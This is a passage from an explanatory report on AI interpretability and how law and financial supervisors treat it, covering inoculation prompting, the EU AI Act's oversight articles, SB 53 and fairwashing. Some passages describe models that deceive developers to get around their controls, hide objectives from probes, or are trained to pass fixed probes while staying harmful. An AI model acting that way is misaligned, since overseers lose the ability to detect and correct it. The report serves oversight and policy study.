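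Another reply is to change the training data and leave the signal alone. *Inoculation Prompting* adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The instruction accounts for the bad examples, so training puts less pressure on the model to become malicious in general. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the models showed much less emergent misalignment in three settings. A second paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), points out that the technique is simpler than steering activations during training because it changes only the prompts.

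Changes to the training data can also hide a fault, which *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns may remain and appear only in certain contexts. It cites an experiment on a small model trained to give risky financial advice. The training instructions that best prevented misalignment in normal use also brought it back most strongly when a user repeated them. In a larger experiment with reinforcement learning, using such instructions, a method called inoculation, reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and the researchers recommended it for commercial models.

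Both replies therefore depend on testing a model in ways its training did not cover. For inoculation, this means trying both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training instruction. For a probe, it means checking the behaviour itself, then whether new probes, other layers and other models can still detect the concept.

Public commitments by developers have focused on written reasoning. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it said it had not directly supervised their chains of thought. It had followed this practice since its first reasoning model in 2024, to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. The commitment covers the text a model writes and not its activations, so a company could honour it and still train against probes. Goodfire openly supports training on activations, and Fel and colleagues call for a more rigorous science of how to do it.

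## Whether regulators should require systems to be interpretable

A voluntary commitment such as OpenAI's lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. A legal duty would be harder to drop, but a regulator that imposes one has to say what counts as interpretable, and to whom. The explanation rights described earlier protect people affected by a decision. Current law comes closest to requiring interpretability in other rules, which concern the people who operate AI systems and the authorities that supervise them.

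### Interpreting an output correctly

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Each system must come with instructions that state its purpose, tested accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a supplier whose system lacks this ability may not have to add it.

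Article 14 covers the people who oversee a system while it runs. The supplier must enable them to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, overrule it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "correctly interpret" its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The European Commission's *Article 14* applies these duties "as appropriate and proportionate". According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), oversight is particularly meant for risks that persist after the supplier has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

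People can interpret an output correctly without understanding how the model produced it. A nurse can interpret a thermometer reading without knowing how the sensor works. A loan officer can interpret a risk score of 14% if they know that about 14 in 100 such applicants default, and that the score is unreliable for seasonal workers. The supplier could give the officer this information even if the score came from a neural network whose workings nobody understands. The most natural reading of the two articles is therefore that they allow black boxes if the supplier documents them well.

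Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. One could argue for a stricter reading, because overseers have to detect anomalies and cannot tell from a score that a model is using a proxy for sex. But a supplier could find the proxy by comparing the model's scores for men and women.

The duties in Article 14 can also conflict. In several of the experiments described above, explanations made people accept more of a model's answers, including wrong ones. A supplier that adds persuasive explanations to help overseers interpret outputs could therefore worsen the automation bias that overseers must watch for under the same article.

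### The missing standards

The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a supplier who follows it meets the requirement it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that an authority that disagrees has to prove the supplier does not comply. In practice, the standards' provisions on interpreting outputs could therefore matter more than the wording of Article 14.

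CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written for the EU AI Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as its start date as a harmonised standard. The standard covers how a supplier manages quality but does not specify what an overseer has to understand.

The standards on transparency and human oversight are still drafts. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) still described the transparency standard as a draft on 3 November 2026. According to the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the oversight draft has sections on helping overseers interpret outputs, training material for overseers, and testing for automation bias. DIN announced that the public in Germany could comment on the oversight draft until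 7 October.

Those comments may not affect the first version. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted a temporary fast track for AI standards, which lets them skip the formal vote after a positive public enquiry and leave the comments for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The standards bodies have some time, since the oversight duties are among those postponed to December 2027.

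The section on automation bias could be the most useful part, because oversight can be tested directly. Suppose overseers review 200 past loan applications with known outcomes, and the model got 40 of them wrong. A standard could require overseers to reject at least 30 of the 40 wrong recommendations and accept at least 144 of the 160 right ones. These figures are illustrative, and the right thresholds would depend on the harm each kind of mistake does. A supplier could pass with explanations, with warnings about unusual cases, or with neither. The test would also reveal when a supplier's explanations only make people agree with the model.

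### What financial supervisors expect

Banks had to follow rules on checking models long before the AI Act. Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, has issued new ones in *Guideline E-23* (2025), which applies to all federally regulated banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. Under the guideline, institutions should set explainability requirements for their models. These may vary with the law and with a model's purpose, autonomy and possible effect on customers. A bank might want reasons for every output of a mortgage model, but only accuracy checks for a model that forecasts how much cash its ATMs need.

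Reviewers independent of the developers then assess whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. When the bank deploys the model, it should make sure the explanations reach the right people. It can still approve a model with known weaknesses if safeguards compensate for them, or if those responsible justify using it anyway. Developers of black-box models should consider whether they need alternative controls. OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline does not prohibit any modelling approach.

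OSFI added guidance on explainability for each stage of a model's life after the industry asked for more, according to *Guideline E-23*, a letter published with the final guideline. The guideline still sets no minimum level of explainability, so two banks could set very different requirements for similar mortgage models and both comply, provided each could defend its choice to OSFI.

Quebec's financial regulator, the AMF, has its own guideline, which starts on the same day, as Décary-Kostiw, Morisset and Godbout (2026) explain in *Quebec’s AMF Issues Guideline on the Use of AI for Financial Institutions*. In its *Guideline for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AMF expects institutions to manage AI systems according to a risk-based classification. In the 2025 draft, it also wanted them to favour systems that minimise risk by prioritising factors such as explainability, security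 and robustness, according to Mondaq's *AMF Publishes Draft Guideline on AI Use by Financial Institutions*.

American bank regulators suggest interpretability but do not require it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by three agencies in April 2026, replaced their 2011 guidance and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It suggests "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as ways to check whether a model's design is sound. The guidance is not enforceable, although regulators can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. It also excludes the systems that are hardest to understand, generative AI and AI agents, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

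The OCC, which regulates national banks, reports in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use those systems. A separate OCC framework (2026) helps examiners evaluate banks' use of what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", including for credit decisions. None of the framework's 16 components, which include human control, testing and auditability, has interpretability or explainability in its title.

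Some banks are looking inside language models anyway. In the October 2026 podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), the two Barclays quantitative analysts discussed their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. Their 2025 paper, *Beyond the Black Box*, applied such methods to financial tasks including sentiment analysis and the detection of bias and false claims. Their work suggests that a bank can have its own reasons to want internal evidence, but it does not show that a supervisor should demand such evidence from every bank. To justify that demand, the supervisor would need to know how many faults the monitoring catches and how many false alarms it raises.

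### What the law asks of frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company might discover such deception by examining the model's activations, but the law does not require it to do so.

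If a company promises in its framework to examine models' internals, SB 53 makes that voluntary commitment enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the commitment vague or leave it out to reduce the risk of penalties.

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with tools that reflect the state of the art. The voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. Its examples of evaluations include question sets, adversarial testing, simulations and model organisms. Under the code, independent evaluators should generally take part. A developer can submit evidence about a model's internal workings, but the code does not require it for release.

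This could change without a new law because the requirement refers to the "state of the art". If most leading developers audited their models' internals before release, as Anthropic has done since 2025, the Commission could reasonably argue that an evaluation without such an audit no longer met the requirement. It would struggle to argue this while developers and researchers still disagree about which methods work.

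No AI law in force appears to require internal evidence, but some let authorities ask for it. The AI Act allows the Commission to request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. For some high-risk systems, an outside assessor can obtain the model's parameters after exhausting other reasonable ways to check it. The audit gap described earlier therefore exists partly because authorities do not use access they could request, and partly because independent auditors have no right to request it.

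### Five possible policies

Governments have several choices between doing nothing and requiring every system to be interpretable.

| Policy | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|
| Fund interpretability research | Money, and a way to tell whether the research is solving real problems |
| Give auditors access to models | A secure place to run the analyses, and auditors who know how |
| Accept internal evidence without requiring it | Error rates for each method, and disclosure of unfavourable results |
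| Require internal evidence | All of the above, and a pass mark |
| Ban opaque models where a readable one performs as well | A fair comparison of the two models |

Funding interpretability research is the easiest measure to justify, because it does not assume that the methods already work. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA, and recommended making interpretability a priority in the next national plan for AI research. It argued that AI is hard to use in defence, or wherever else lives are at stake, if nobody can predict what it will do.

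The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes much the same priority, paid for through grants, prizes, tax credits and government promises to buy the results. It also recommends that federal agencies sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. Government experts would look for weaknesses that matter to national security, and the researchers would try to fix them using the models' internals. This has an advantage over general funding because a demonstrated weakness gives the researchers a clear test of success.

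The memo's remaining proposal is that agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work. They could count opacity against a system when they compare bids. This could affect many purchases. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an inventory of 3,611 federal uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". To apply the preference, though, agencies would need a way to rank systems by interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that defining such a ranking is currently challenging, and that standard measures may be premature. If agencies applied the preference now, a vendor could probably improve its score with a convincing explanation screen.

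If regulators accept internal evidence but do not require it, developers could submit only the results that favour them. Suppose a model has a hidden objective, and a developer runs five independent probes that each have an even chance of detecting it. There is about a 97% chance that at least one probe will miss the objective, which gives the developer a favourable result to show the regulator. A regulator that accepts internal evidence should therefore require developers to register their tests in advance and report every result.

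### Whether a regulator could measure compliance

A mandate makes sense only if a regulator can state a standard, somebody competent can check it, and the benefit exceeds the cost.

Regulators could state a clear interpretability requirement for small decision models. They could require a credit scorecard to use at most ten factors, show the points for each, and never raise an applicant's score for an extra late payment. Anyone with the scorecard could check all three, so everyone would agree on whether a lender had complied. Compliance would not guarantee fair or accurate decisions.

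Setting a standard for explanations of a black box is much harder. Suppose a regulator requires a simple summary of a model to match the model's decisions for at least 95% of applicants. If 40 out of 1,000 applicants are seasonal workers, a summary could be wrong about every one of them, right about everyone else, and pass with 96%. The regulator could require 95% within each group, but then it would have to know which groups to test. And as the comparison of LIME and SHAP showed, two methods can give different answers about the same applicant without either being mistaken.

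International standards do not fill this gap. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg, lists a 2025 specification on explainability and interpretability. However, the specification's title refers to "objectives and approaches", which suggests a guide to the choices more than a minimum standard that systems must meet.

For large language models, a regulator could instead require a specific method, such as an audit with sparse autoencoders. A law that required such audits in 2024 would soon have looked dated, given Google DeepMind's later disappointment with sparse autoencoders. Developers would have kept producing the audit reports because the law required them.

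A requirement to report how well a method works would stay useful for longer, because developers could choose any method as long as they tested it on models with and without known faults and published the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The auditing experiments showed that these rates may not hold for a commercial model, so a test that found no faults in one would deserve little weight. The rates are therefore useful to disclose but much less suitable as a condition of release.

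### Who would check it

Under the AI Act, suppliers assess most of the listed high-risk systems themselves, including credit scorers and hiring software. Outside assessors mainly assess biometric systems. If the Act required interpretability, the supplier of a credit model would usually be the first to decide whether the model was interpretable enough. An authority could check later, perhaps after a complaint. Canada's guideline goes somewhat further by requiring reviewers who are independent of the developers, although both may work for the same bank.

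Few people outside the leading companies could audit a frontier model, even with full access. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) sets out a research agenda that aims to make this easier. Experts in a subject such as medicine would question a model, receive explanations in terms they know, and order corrections without needing to understand neural networks. Barez observes that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action". The proposed system could help provide the auditors that a mandate would require, but it is a research plan, so a government cannot yet count on it.

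The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks the country needs a regulator before it needs a technique for interpreting AI. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), identifies opacity as a threat to rights, since nobody can tell why a system produced a result. It calls for an AI law and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties for companies that damage people's rights. Such a regulator could develop the expertise to judge evidence about a system's internal workings. Until then, requiring such evidence would mostly produce documents that officials cannot assess.

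### The price in security, secrecy and accuracy

Letting auditors run their analyses without taking a copy of the weights limits the risk of theft. But the developer then controls the equipment, so auditors need a way to confirm that they are examining the model the public will use.

Small models raise different problems because their scorecards are easy to read. A competitor could copy a scorecard after a single leak, and applicants who knew the rules could change their behavior to score higher. Such changes help both applicants and lenders if the scorecard rewards paying off debt, but if it rewards having a landline, people will get landlines and the factor will stop predicting repayment. A lender could reduce both risks by showing the full scorecard only to its regulator.

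Readable models may also be less accurate. Suppose a lender decides 100,000 applications a year and the best readable model is one percentage point less accurate than its neural network. The readable model then makes 1,000 more mistakes a year. It does better overall only if people who can read it catch more than 1,000 mistakes that they would otherwise have missed. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the formula did not catch more mistakes, although specialists who studied the whole model might.

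A mandated test can also lose its value. If the law names a probe, developers have a reason to train models until they pass it, and the training experiments showed that a model can pass a fixed probe and remain harmful. A regulator could keep some of its tests secret and change them often, but it could then tell developers less about what the law requires.

These drawbacks are smallest where a readable model performs as well as a black box. In her 2019 paper against explaining black boxes, Cynthia Rudin suggested that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model with the same performance exists. She also suggested a milder rule, under which organisations that use a black box must report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

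The stricter rule depends on a comparison that the lender has little reason to make fairly. A lender that prefers its neural network can build a poor scorecard and report that it performed worse. The rule also needs a margin of error for "the same performance". If two models disagree about 10% of applicants, measuring the difference in their accuracy to within one percentage point takes a test set of roughly 3,800 people, while the test set for the German credit data mentioned earlier had 200.

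The milder rule would be a sensible start for credit, benefits and similar decisions based on tables of data. Training a second, interpretable model costs a lender little, and customers and regulators could see from the published gap in accuracy what they gain from the opaque one. Where the gap was close to zero, the regulator could ask the lender to justify using the opaque model. The rule would do little for chatbots, since no interpretable model can do what they do.

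### When the party under scrutiny writes the explanation

A developer debugging its own model wants an accurate explanation, but a lender accused of discrimination may prefer a flattering one, and under most of the rules above the lender writes the explanation. In the paper on adversarial contexts mentioned earlier, Bordt and colleagues argue that this difference in incentives makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for many legal purposes.

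A complex model has no single correct post-hoc explanation. The provider chooses the method, its settings and the people it compares the applicant with, and each choice can change the explanation. A lender can therefore produce several explanations, discard the embarrassing ones and send the rest without lying. Lenders can already do a mild form of this in American credit notices by choosing the comparison group.

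Bordt and colleagues also doubt that an examiner can solve the problem by checking explanations. To check one, the examiner has to query the model, and an examiner who can query the model can test directly whether it discriminates, so the explanation adds little. They seem right that explanations add little as proof, but seem to understate a little how useful they are, because an examiner with thousands of possible tests may still want a hint about where to start. The examiner should choose the method that supplies the hint.

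Researchers call the deliberate version "fairwashing". Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2019, showed that a company could present a simple set of rules that matched its black box in most cases but looked considerably fairer. A year later, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed that a model could discriminate by race while those two methods reported harmless reasons. Both papers show that such deception is possible, but they are not evidence that lenders practice it. An honest lender could also mislead people in the same way by accident.

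A duty to explain automated decisions is safer when the regulator fixes the explanation method and the comparison group in advance, and the company has to keep the model so that others can rerun it. A scorecard leaves less room for selective explanation because the regulator can read the rule itself, but the regulator still has to check that the lender uses that scorecard.

Frontier developers have the same conflict of interest, since they choose which internal findings to publish and often write the labels for their models' features. A label such as "fictional content" sounds much less alarming than "believes this is a test", and both might fit the same examples. An outside auditor should at least see those examples and try labelling the feature independently.

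### Seeing a system without having power over it

Even an honest explanation to a competent regulator may change nothing. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford criticise the assumption that people who can see inside a system can hold it to account. They list ten limits of transparency. Disclosure without the power to force change can leave a harmful practice in place even after everyone knows about it. An organisation can also use disclosure to bury the important facts in a mass of others. And disclosure can leave individuals to find the information, understand it and act on it themselves.

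They recommend examining the people who built a system, the organisation that profits from it and the rules that govern it, as well as its inner workings. The Uber case fits this advice. An explanation might have helped a driver whose account the software had deactivated, but the driver needed a person with the authority to restore the account, and understanding the software would not have provided one.

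This is a good argument against relying on transparency alone, but a weaker one against transparency itself, because an authority also needs to know when to use its power. Caputo likewise argues that being able to understand what an American government agency did is "a precondition for" accountability, but not accountability itself. Caputo would have agencies keep a file on every AI system they use in a decision, covering its purpose, tests and versions. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard, so an agency could lose its case because of a poor audit. Caputo considers interpretability more speculative, but thinks it might one day let courts check the substance of a decision.

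The Joint Committee on Human Rights is concerned that large developers pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often smaller and less able to find or prevent harm. Requiring a hospital to understand the model it bought would make this worse if the supplier had no duty to help. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. For a fault inside the model, that will usually be the developer.

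The same internal evidence can therefore have very different effects in different places. Suppose an audit finds strong evidence that a new model has a hidden objective. SB 53 gives California no general power to block the release, although the state could penalise a company that misreported the finding or broke its own framework. In the EU, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.
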